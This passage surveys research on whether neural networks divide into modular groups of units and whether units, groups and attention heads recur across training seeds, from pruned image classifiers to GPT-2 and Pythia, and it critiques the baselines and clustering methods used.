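A network with a few large weights and many small ones may have a low n-cut by chance, even if training did not organise the weights. Filan and colleagues therefore compare each network with copies whose weights they have randomly shuffled within each layer. In the four-unit example, two strong and two weak weights can be placed in six ways. Two of these allow an n-cut of 0.18. In the other four, both strong weights connect to the same unit, and the best division into two groups has an n-cut of 1.05. A trained network passes the test if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

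An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. The networks classified small images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10). Filan and colleagues trained ten networks on each dataset, then pruned them, removing weak connections until 90 per cent of the weights were zero. They divided each network into four groups and compared it with 320 shuffled versions. They then repeated the experiment with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

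| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

A network with no special organisation would have a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles about once in 321 tries, so most of these results are far beyond chance. The exception is CIFAR-10 without dropout, where only one network passed and five had higher n-cuts than all of their own shuffles. These networks classified only about 42 per cent of test images correctly, but the networks trained with dropout were no more accurate and nine of them passed, so poor performance does not explain the difference.

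The differences are reliable but small. In the MNIST networks trained without dropout, on average 50 per cent of a group's edge weight leads out of the group, compared with 51 per cent in the shuffles. Even in the best case, Fashion-MNIST with dropout, 43 per cent does, compared with 50 per cent in the shuffles. Untrained networks have n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45, or roughly 60 per cent. Filan and colleagues remarked that the trained networks were still "rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

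### What makes a network easier to divide

Training could lower the n-cut just by repeatedly changing the weights, even if the network learns nothing. To test this, the 2020 study trained networks on images made of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and their n-cuts stayed at the level of untrained networks until pruning began. Pruning lowered the n-cuts, but no further than would be expected if the pruned weights were shuffled. With only 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and after pruning all ten had lower n-cuts than every shuffled version. The organisation therefore seems to depend on the network learning something, even if what it learns is arbitrary.

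In pruned networks, both the pattern of surviving connections and their strengths contribute to the result. Shuffling only the surviving weights, while leaving the zeros in place, produced lower n-cuts than shuffling all the weights, but the trained networks had even lower n-cuts.

The 2021 study covered more types of network, with 12 groups and usually 50 shuffles, and its results varied more. In fully connected networks, dropout lowered the n-cut both in absolute terms and relative to the shuffles. Two common penalties on large weights lowered it before pruning but made the networks less divisible relative to their shuffles. In small convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, pruning gave no advantage over the shuffles. A larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 usually passed the test only after both dropout and pruning. Six published models trained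 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, all divided more cleanly than their shuffles.

The number of groups also matters. Filan and colleagues found similar results for 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, but with two groups, none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks passed. A claim that a network divides cleanly is therefore incomplete without the number of groups.

One experiment used a task that a network can solve by processing each half of an image separately and then combining the results. Each image contained two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. In the control version, both halves showed the same digit, which was also the answer. Networks trained on the sums were more divisible relative to their shuffles than the control networks were, although their raw n-cuts were no lower. This is some evidence that the measure detects a division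 of labour, but the experiment did not check whether the groups corresponded to the two halves.

Another problem is that the n-cut can change when the network's behaviour does not, as Filan (2024) points out in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we divide such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiply its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes the same function. Doing this to unit a in the example raises the weights to b and d from 1 and 0.1 to 10 and 1. Counting only the four connections shown, the n-cut of the best division rises from 0.18 to 0.41. When training networks to have low n-cuts, Filan held the size of each unit's incoming weights fixed, since otherwise training could lower the n-cut by rescaling alone. Comparisons of weight groups between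 seeds need a similar precaution, because two networks could differ in their n-cuts, and even in their groups, only because of scale.

### A recurring score without recurring groups

All ten Fashion-MNIST networks divided more cleanly than their shuffles, but this doesn't mean the same groups formed each time, because the n-cut doesn't show which units belong to a group or what they do. If we exchange the strong and weak weights in the four-unit example, the best n-cut is still 0.18, but a is now grouped with d instead of b. Similarly, two training runs could both produce an n-cut of 1.88 even if one separated units that process the top of an image from those that process the bottom, and the other separated units for round shapes from units for straight ones.

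In these experiments, networks trained from different seeds can each be divided into groups to a modest degree. But the experiments compare each network only with shuffled versions of itself, and showing that the same groups recur would require matching them across seeds.

### Do the groups matter to the network?

A group with strong internal connections might still have no particular function. To test this, the 2020 study divided one Fashion-MNIST network into ten groups, split each group by layer, and switched off the resulting sets of units one at a time. A set counted as important if it made up at least 5 per cent of its layer and switching it off lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than switching off any of 100 random sets of the same size. Some sets met these conditions. Many others were too small, or lowered accuracy more than the random sets did but by less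 than a percentage point.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to several kinds of image classifier and also tried groups based on correlated activations. The researchers ranked each group against 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, then combined the rankings into a single statistic that depends most on the highest-ranked groups. Random groups would score about 0.98. In fully connected MNIST networks, groups based on weights across the whole network scored 2.13 for damage to accuracy, and groups based on correlations scored 1.46. But the typical correlation-based group in these networks did slightly less damage than a random set. Clustering found more highly important groups than chance would, but also many unremarkable ones.

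Hod and colleagues also tested whether the units in a group respond to related features. For each group, they generated an image that activated all the units as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate the whole group, the units probably detect related features. The groups generally did better than random sets of units. For groups based on correlation, the test is partly circular, since units whose activations rise and fall together should be easy to activate together. The result is more informative for groups based on weights, which they found without using activations.

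However, the groups were not specialised by class. Hod and colleagues tested whether switching off a group hurt performance on some classes much more than others, as it would if the group's units were for recognising sevens, for example. In almost every condition, the damage was not significantly more uneven across classes than with random sets of units, and it was often less uneven. A researcher looking for one group per output category will probably not find it.

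Groups based on weights and groups based on correlations scored about equally well overall on these tests, but similar scores do not show that the two methods put the same units together.

### Units that are active together

To group units by co-firing, one runs many inputs through the network and calculates the correlation between every pair of units. This gives a table of similarities that a clustering algorithm can divide. A common way to score the division is modularity, which measures how much more similar the members of each group are than one would expect by chance. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives the standard formula, due to Newman and Girvan:

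Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the similarity of units i and j, kᵢ is the sum of unit i's similarities to all the others, and W is the sum over all pairs. δ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. kᵢkⱼ/2W is the similarity expected if each unit's total stayed the same but was distributed without regard to groups. Without this term, putting every unit into one group would always give the highest score.

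Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between units in different pairs. Each unit's total is 1.2 and W is 2.4, so the expected similarity is 1.2 × 1.2 / 4.8 = 0.3. Making each pair its own group gives Q = 0.33. Putting all four units in one group gives 0, and pairing the dissimilar units gives −0.42. An algorithm that maximises Q can therefore choose the number of groups as well as their members, whereas spectral clustering needs the number in advance.

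The groups depend heavily on how negative correlations are treated. Many studies use absolute or squared correlations, which treat two units as similar if one always rises when the other falls. In the letter-reading network from the earlier example, units 1 and 2 responded more to vowels and units 3 and 4 more to consonants. With signed correlations, they form two clear pairs. But all six absolute correlations among them are at least 0.96, so maximising modularity puts all four units into a single group. That group encodes the difference between vowels and consonants, so calling it a vowel group or a consonant group would be a mistake.

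*FlowGenesis* (2026) checks its groups on images that were not used to form them, a simple control that earlier work often lacked. It recorded the hidden activations of its image-classifying networks on 1,000 test images, formed at most five groups from the signed correlations between units on half of the images, and recalculated the correlations on the other half. For Fashion-MNIST, three groups of strongly correlated units were still visible in the second half, which rules out the possibility that they existed only because of the particular images used to find them. Both halves used the same trained network, so this control does not test whether the groups would recur after retraining.

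### Correlation with inputs and outputs

Units can also be grouped by how they relate to the network's inputs and outputs. Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, describes each hidden unit by a list of its correlations with every input and every output. For a digit classifier with 14 by 14 pixel images and ten output units, each list has 206 numbers. If two lists differ only in that all the signs are reversed, Watanabe treats the units as having the same role and flips one of the lists. Agglomerative clustering with Ward's method then builds a tree of units, at each step merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the total squared spread within clusters.

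The average list for a cluster can be drawn as a picture of the pixels the cluster depends on, next to its correlations with the ten digits. With four clusters, one was linked to dark pixels where a 6 would be drawn and light pixels where a 7 would be, and it correlated positively with the answer "6" and negatively with "7". Another was associated with a region shaped like a 0. Other clusters were harder to describe, such as one that correlated positively with "2" and "6" and negatively with "0", "4" and "9".

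A second network predicted the prices of taro, radishes and carrots from the previous 36 months of prices. Its three main clusters had similar correlations with the three predictions, so Watanabe would have had trouble telling them apart by those correlations alone. But they drew on different past prices. One relied on prices from one month earlier and from one, two and three years earlier, which captures seasonal patterns. Another relied most on prices from 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third made little use of seasonal patterns.

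Watanabe calls the correlation between a unit and an output the unit's "effect" on that output, but correlation does not establish an effect. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on any output, yet it can correlate strongly with one if both depend on the same pixels. Watanabe acknowledges that there is no way to determine which clustering criterion represents a network best.

### Groups by response and groups by effect

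Watanabe's lists combine what drives a unit with what the unit appears to influence. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, separated the two and found that they lead to different groups. They call a similarity measure upstream if it depends on how units respond to inputs, and downstream if it depends on how units affect the output or the error. They used two measures of each kind.

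| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | their activations vary together across inputs, in the same or opposite directions |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | small changes to the same pixels alter both of their activations |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | small changes to their activations alter the same outputs |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | changing one unit's activation alters how the error depends on the other's |

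The last measure is the absolute value of the average of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ over inputs, where L is the error and hᵢ is the activation of unit i. Each measure also has a normalised version that removes differences in overall size, making eight measures in total. For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the highest-modularity division of each hidden layer.

In their first experiment, Lange and colleagues trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, using 30 settings of dropout and weight penalties with nine runs of each. They kept the 249 of the 270 networks that reached 80 per cent accuracy on test images. The search rarely found more than six groups in a layer.

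The score used to compare two sets of groups for the same layer is near 0 when the groups are unrelated and near 1 when one set predicts the other. The four upstream measures produced similar groups, and so did the four downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups. The same was true in wider and deeper networks.

Upstream and downstream measures can group the same units differently, as an invented layer of four units shows. Units P and Q are active when the current letter is a vowel, and units R and S are active when it begins a word. The two properties are unrelated. P and R influence the output for tongue height, while Q and S influence the output for stress. An upstream measure therefore groups P with Q and R with S, while a downstream measure groups P with R and Q with S. Each division has a modularity of 0.5 by its own measure and −0.5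 by the other, so neither is even a rough approximation of the other.

Lange and colleagues similarly took the groups found in their networks with one measure and calculated their modularity under another, because two divisions with different members might still score about equally well on the same similarities. The results confirmed the split between upstream and downstream groups.

They also checked how much of the pattern came from training. The downstream measures already largely agreed with one another in untrained networks, so some of that agreement reflects the architecture or the measures themselves. The upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly increased the agreement between the two families, so the two could converge further on other tasks. All the networks classified handwritten digits, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that this task may not have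 a natural solution in separate parts.

Lange and colleagues expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many units, but it raised modularity more than either weight penalty did and hardly changed the number of groups. Dropout had made units behave like near-copies of one another, which strengthened the similarities within each group. The effect was weaker in the wider networks. This redundancy may also be why dropout lowered the n-cut in the work of Filan and colleagues. Hinton had noticed weight decay producing near-copies in the family-tree network, though only in pairs. A high modularity score can therefore mean that a network has several spare copies of each detector, rather than parts with separate jobs.

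A layer can therefore have one set of groups by response and another by effect, and both can be real. After retraining, one set might recur and the other might not, so anyone claiming that groups recur has to name the similarity measure as well as the clustering method. Tests that switch units off measure effects rather than responses. If a group of vowel detectors feeds several unrelated outputs, switching it off may cause scattered errors even though its members all respond to vowels. Lange and colleagues compared groups only within the same layer of the same network, so their study does not show which kind of group is more likely to recur.

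### Grouping the parts of language models

Researchers have recently applied the same clustering tools to language models, though often to parts larger than single units. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped blocks of weights by effect in three versions of Llama 2. They used pruning to measure how much each block mattered for different datasets, related the datasets to the skills they test, and connected blocks that supported similar skills. Each group of blocks had a distinct mix of skills, but when they clustered the skills themselves, the clusters did not match standard categories such as memory or language.

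The main control was to train the model further while changing only the blocks in one group, then do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen blocks. The group's weights changed more than those of the random blocks, but accuracy was not clearly higher. Training all the blocks worked best. The groups may still describe how the model uses its weights, but they did not help in choosing which blocks to train to improve a skill.

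*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) links single units that repeatedly contribute to the same predictions and tests the resulting groups by switching them off on new prompts. As with Sanger's contributions, the groups consist of units that matter together, so they need not match groups based on co-firing alone. Units that matter for almost every prompt complicate any such method because they co-occur with everything. Subtracting the expected number of links, as modularity does, reduces the problem.

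*The Communication Map of a Transformer* shows that the clustering algorithm itself can cause groupings to disagree. The study examined the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, an early language model. These components move information between positions in the text. The study linked heads by the communication channels it detected between them, then used Louvain, a standard algorithm for maximising modularity, to divide the 133 heads in the largest connected part. Louvain makes random choices, so it has its own seed. With the first seed, it found five groups with a modularity of 0.283.

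Nine further runs of the algorithm on the same links gave modularity scores between 0.264 and 0.285. The study compared the groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groups and about 0 for chance agreement. The groups from the first run scored an average of 0.84 against those from the other runs, with a low of 0.67. Despite this variation, all five induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, stayed together in every run.

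If the groups from two separately trained networks agreed at 0.8, the remaining difference could come entirely from the clustering algorithm. Researchers can check this by running the algorithm several times on each network before comparing the networks.

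## Retraining the network and matching its units and groups

The first large test of whether units and groups recur across seeds used image classifiers, and later tests have used language models. The networks perform almost equally well, but fewer single units recur than that might suggest. The result depends on the layer, the kind of unit and how much agreement would be expected by chance.

### Four image classifiers

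Li and colleagues trained four networks on ImageNet from different seeds, using an architecture based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The networks labelled between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly, so any internal differences had almost no effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues compared five convolutional layers, each with 96 to 384 filters, and counted each filter as one unit.

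For each layer, they calculated the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in another across the validation images. They then paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching gives each unit in the first network its most highly correlated partner in the second, so several units can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each partner only once and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total correlation.

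The two methods can disagree, as these invented correlations show.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unit B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unit C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Semi-matching pairs both A and B with unit 1. One-to-one matching has to pair B with unit 2, so B's correlation with its partner drops from 0.8 to 0.3, even though unit 1 behaves like B. Li and colleagues saw many such drops. They suggested that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same job, such as six units for faces in one network and five in the other, which would leave one face unit without a partner.

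In the first layer, most units had the same partner under both methods. The best pairs had correlations near 1, so some units recur almost exactly. Others have no counterpart, since the worst pairs had correlations near 0.3 even with semi-matching. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in this layer unchanged.

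The deeper layers matched less well. In the first layer, 17 per cent of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, but in the fourth layer 92 per cent had none. Li and colleagues did not calculate how high the best correlation would be by chance, so the moderate correlations are hard to judge. The failures to match in the fourth layer are more convincing, since each unit was compared with 384 candidates.

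### Shared subspaces, at least in the early layers

A unit without a partner in the other network may still correspond to a combination of that network's units. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each unit in one network as a weighted sum of units in the other. They penalized the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of the weights to zero. If the predictions are still accurate under a strong penalty, a few units in one network are enough to reproduce each unit in the other.

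| Layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, penalty 0.001 | Error, penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.172 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.392 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.462 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

At the strongest penalty, the error is about 0.5 in every layer, presumably because hardly any weights remain, so 0.5 is a rough estimate of the error of a map that predicts nothing. In the first two layers, a penalty of 0.001 removes most of the weights but barely raises the error. At this penalty, the second-layer map uses an average of 2.5 units to predict each unit. For the first layer, Li and colleagues preferred a slightly stronger penalty, which gave an average of 4.7 units and an error of 0.235.

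Li and colleagues concluded that different networks share low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different units. Their evidence comes from the first two layers. In the other three, the maps predicted poorly even without a penalty, and they could not tell whether the networks really differed or the maps had trained badly. Bad training may be the cause, because in every layer a mild penalty of 0.0001 gave a lower error than no penalty. In the third layer, it reduced the error from 0.434 to 0.383.

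Li and colleagues also looked for matching groups by putting the units of two networks into one table of correlations and applying spectral clustering. One cluster in the second layer contained four units from one network and three from the other, all responding most strongly to green objects. Another contained three units from each network, which responded to red and magenta objects. In the deeper layers, some clusters contained units from only one network.

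These clusters are good examples of a role that recurs with a different number of units, but they are weaker evidence that the two networks have the same groups. Correlations between the networks helped form the clusters, so clusters with units from both networks will appear wherever those units correlate. A stricter test would cluster each network separately and compare the results.

Units with the same role can differ greatly in how strongly they activate. In the second layer, a unit that responds to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. Clustering by unscaled Euclidean distance could therefore put these units in different groups.

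### A score that allows for chance

Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring units in GPT-2 and subtracted a baseline for chance. Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads followed by a block of ordinary hidden units, and the study examined the hidden units in these blocks. A unit's score is its highest correlation with any unit in the same model trained from another seed, minus its highest correlation with any unit in a randomly rotated version of that other model:

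score = maxⱼ corr(k, j) − maxⱼ corr(k, j′)

Here k is the unit being scored, j runs over the units of the other model, and j′ runs over the rotated units. Rotation replaces every unit with a mixture of all the units in the layer. This preserves the layer's information, but the original units no longer have any special role. A high score means that k resembles one unit of the other model more closely than it resembles any of the random mixtures.

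Suppose the other model has only two units, U and V, which are uncorrelated and vary by the same amount. Unit K correlates at 0.9 with U and 0.1 with V, while unit L correlates at 0.64 with both. A 45-degree rotation replaces U and V with (U + V)/√2 and (U − V)/√2.

| | Best original unit | Best rotated unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.90 | (0.9 + 0.1)/√2 = 0.71 | 0.19 |
| L | 0.64 | (0.64 + 0.64)/√2 = 0.91 | −0.27 |

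U and V together predict 82 per cent of the variance of K and the same share of the variance of L. The other model therefore represents both equally well, but only K has its own counterpart there. The score tests whether single units recur (level one), so a low score is not evidence against the recurrence of groups and subspaces (level two).

With only two units, even an excellent match gets a low score, because the rotated units still contain a lot of U. A layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units. If K had a correlation of 0.9 with one of them, and they were all uncorrelated with one another, the best rotated unit would typically correlate with K at less than 0.1, and K would score more than 0.8. Units in real models are correlated with one another, which raises the baseline.

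### How many units pass, and when

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied this score to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. They compared one reference model with the other four on 5 million tokens (words or word fragments) and called a unit universal if it scored above 0.5. For the baseline, they multiplied the activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which mixes the units but, unlike a rotation, does not preserve distances. The table shows the percentage of units that passed, averaged across models.

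| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

About one unit in eighteen therefore passes at the last checkpoint. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the number of universal units, so many units must have scores near the cut-off, and the universal units form a continuum with the rest rather than a separate class. According to Nandan and colleagues, Gurnee's team found that passing units tend to correspond to interpretable features of the text.

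Most of the increase had already happened by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, so universal units appear early, but these data don't establish how early. More than 80 per cent of universal units were still universal at the next checkpoint, and this figure exceeded 90 per cent in layers 10 and 11, near the output. Universal units in the lower middle layers were less likely to remain universal.

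Nandan and colleagues tested whether these units matter by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Zeroing the universal units changed the predictions substantially and raised the error, and the effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Zeroing non-universal units had little effect.

This result is hard to interpret because the size of the comparison group is unclear. Nandan and colleagues describe it both as a set of control units and as all the non-universal units. If they switched off all the non-universal units, the model lost about 95 per cent of the hidden units in these blocks and hardly changed, which would be remarkable. The result may also arise because universal units are more active. Setting a highly active unit to zero is a bigger change than zeroing one that is usually near zero, so a fair control group would match the universal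 units in number, layer and typical activation.

### A baseline that may change with model size

Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller share of universal units in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small, which has about a third as many weights. Shi and colleagues point out that the baseline could produce this difference without larger models having more idiosyncratic units. If the highest correlation with rotated units grows faster with model size than the highest correlation with real units, fewer units will count as universal even if their counterparts are just as good.

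For example, suppose a unit's best match has a correlation of 0.75 in both models, but the baseline is 0.2 in the small model and 0.3 in the larger one. The unit's score falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so it no longer counts as universal.

The baseline could rise or fall as models grow. If units were uncorrelated, it would fall as layers widened, because rotation would spread each unit over more mixtures. It could rise if the activations of larger models were concentrated along a few strong directions, since nearly every rotated unit would then contain those directions. Shi and colleagues raise the objection as a possibility and do not test it on GPT-2, but they found a similar effect when comparing image models with LLaMA-1 language models of increasing size. Before they corrected for chance, similarity rose with model size (rank correlation 0.68). After the correction, the correlation was −0.85,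 because the similarity expected by chance had risen faster than the measured similarity.

They propose using the same baseline for every model size. Reporting the two correlations separately would also help, including for the training checkpoints. A rise from 4.74 to 5.71 per cent could come from better matches, a lower baseline or both. The objection does not affect the basic finding that some units in GPT-2 Small have much closer counterparts than random mixtures would provide.

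### Rotating the units of twelve language models

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, used rotation to test whole layers. They studied the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through a transformer and to which each layer adds its output. Each position in the list counts as one unit. Many researchers have assumed that these units are arbitrary, and that only directions built from many units carry meaning.

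De Varda and colleagues pair each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, ignoring the sign of the correlation. They choose the pairs using one set of sentences and measure the correlations on another, so a pair that matched by luck will probably have a weaker correlation on the second set. They then repeat the procedure after randomly rotating one model's representations. The rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so any drop in the correlations must come from the loss of the original units.

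They compared Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 11 models from five other families and with a second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The mean difference was only 0.021 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), but it was positive for all 12 pairs of models. The two Pythia-160M models matched best, at 0.30, and rotation reduced their correlation by about as much as for the other pairs.

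De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would produce the best matches. This rotation produced better matches than the original units in every comparison, and much better ones when the target was another model. They therefore call the original units "partially canonical", meaning that these units recur more than random mixtures do but much less than the best mixtures do. The original units also matched linguistic features and recordings of human brain activity slightly better than rotated units did.

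A correlation of 0.30 means that a unit's best partner typically accounts for only about 9 per cent of its variance, so most of what a residual-stream unit does has no single counterpart in the other seed. A minority of units could still recur well despite the low average. If rotation lowered the correlation by 0.4 for 5 per cent of the units and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be 0.02, almost exactly what de Varda and colleagues found. A small drop for every unit would give the same average, so distinguishing the two cases would require the distribution across units.

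The advantage of the original units seems to be mostly learned. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five model sizes. Before training, the mean advantage was 0.003, not significantly different from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and the largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 steps. They suggest that Adam, a training method that scales each weight's update separately, may be one cause, since theorems that predict matching units do not cover the residual stream.

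They also cite work by Khosla and colleagues (2026) on networks for vision and hearing, where the original units came much closer to the best possible rotation. Single units may therefore recur more strongly in those networks than in language models, although recurring units are hard to find in the residual stream. Unlike residual-stream units, the hidden units that Gurnee and colleagues examined each pass their total through a fixed curve, which gives every unit a role that a mixture of units could not take over.

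### Groups fixed by the architecture

The groups discussed so far come from a clustering algorithm, but some architectures divide units into groups before training begins. The original AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and units in three of its layers received input from only half of the preceding layer. Li and colleagues removed this division to study only the groups that form naturally.

Recurrence is easier to test when the division into groups is fixed. In an ordinary layer of four units, all 24 orderings are equivalent. If the layer consists of two separate halves of two units each, only eight orderings are equivalent, because one can swap the units within a half or exchange the halves, but cannot move a single unit to the other half. Each group has the same members in every run, so one only has to test whether the groups take on the same roles.

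Attention heads are groups of this kind. Each head has its own weights and produces a table showing how strongly each token draws on itself and each earlier token. These tables are easy to compare across seeds because their rows and columns stand for tokens, not units. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used them in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* to compare heads in 26 architectures, with 50 training runs for each smaller architecture and five for each one the size of GPT-2 Small.

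They scored a head in four steps:

1. Give the same prompt to two trained models and calculate the cosine similarity between the head's table and that of each head in the same layer of the other model. This similarity is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and 0 if they have no overlap.
2. Average the similarities over a set of prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which identifies the best partner.
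4. Repeat with all the other training runs and average the results.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Scores typically dipped in the middle layers, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Allowing matches between heads in any layer raised the scores slightly but left the pattern the same. Most heads still matched one at a similar depth, although those in the middle layers matched more often with heads in neighbouring layers.

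A score of 0.70 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because quite different heads can have similar tables. For example, one head might spread its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones, while another always attends to the token just before. For a prompt of n tokens, the cosine similarity of their tables is √(Hₙ/n), where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which gives 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that scores fell sharply as prompts grew from five to 50 tokens, and this effect of prompt length may explain part of the fall. A baseline from unrelated heads would show how much of each score reflects a shared role.

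Heads in the same layer resembled one another more in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. If all eight heads in a layer do much the same thing, each will easily match a head from another run. Middle heads are more distinctive, so they are harder to match. The dip could therefore reflect greater specialisation as well as less recurrence.

How often heads recur also depends on how the model is trained, so a figure for one training method may not apply to another. Switching from Adam to AdamW, a version that shrinks the weights separately from the main update, raised the scores substantially in models with eight or 12 layers and hardly changed how well they predicted text. Layers with larger weights in the part of the head that determines what it looks for tended to have lower scores, which may explain why shrinking the weights helps.

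Bali and colleagues also switched off individual heads. In later layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy. Nandan and colleagues found the opposite for hidden units, where the recurring ones mattered more. Redundancy might explain the difference. A head with several near-copies in its own layer will recur easily, but switching it off does little damage because the copies can replace it.

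Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was more stable than the heads that feed into it, but they measured the two differently. They matched the heads one by one, whereas they compared residual streams using centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among inputs and is unaffected by rotating the units. The two scores have no common scale, so they do not show how much more stable the residual stream is. The result is also consistent with the findings of de Varda and colleagues, because a layer can preserve the similarities among inputs even when few of its units have close counterparts.

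### The same layout with different heads

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared how four small language models arrange their inputs. The models differed only in their seeds and the order of their training data, and each had two layers of eight attention heads. For the comparison, they used numbers called susceptibilities rather than activations, calculating 16 for each token in its context, one per head.

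The researchers estimate a susceptibility by sampling many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, favouring versions that still predict text well. They then check whether changes to a head that harm the model overall also harm its prediction of a given token. If so, the susceptibility is negative, and the head probably helps to predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head makes the token less likely. Two tokens with similar susceptibilities across the heads depend on those heads in similar ways.

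Wang and colleagues plotted 260,000 tokens with UMAP, a method that draws items with similar lists close together. The tokens formed a long, thin shape, with word endings along one side and repeated sequences, which a model can predict by copying from earlier in the text, along the other. A fin-shaped projection contained spaces that follow other spaces. All four models produced much the same shape, with the same kinds of token in the same places, but the heads responsible differed between models.

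| Seed | Heads that attend to the previous token | Heads that attend to the current token | Heads that continue a repeated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The first number gives the layer and the second gives the head. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter that head 1:6 continues repeated sequences in seed 1 while head 1:0 does so in seed 2. The number of heads used for these three roles is more informative, with five in seeds 1 and 4 and three in seeds 2 and 3. Matching heads one-to-one between a seed with five and a seed with three would leave some heads without a partner, even though every role recurs.

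The evidence for a shared layout has limits. Wang and colleagues compared the plots by eye, and UMAP can distort large distances. In seed 1, a single direction accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and it mainly reflected each token's average susceptibility across all heads. Four models could therefore produce similar long shapes even if they had little more than this average in common. The position of the repeated sequences is stronger evidence, because it depends on differences between heads. The layout also developed differently across seeds, with the fin separating from the main body during training in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

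Some of the agreement probably comes from the training data, as with NETtalk's three networks. All four models were trained on text in which spaces often follow other spaces, and Wang and colleagues note that their way of splitting text into tokens probably made the fin more prominent.

### Why clusters can change when the layout does not

A clustering algorithm can find different clusters in two networks even when both lay out the inputs in the same way. Suppose 100 inputs lie at equal intervals along a line, in the same order in both networks. Because the line has no gaps, an algorithm that must form two groups has to divide it at an arbitrary point. If it divides the line after the 40th input in one network and after the 60th in the other, 20 inputs change groups even though their positions are the same in both.

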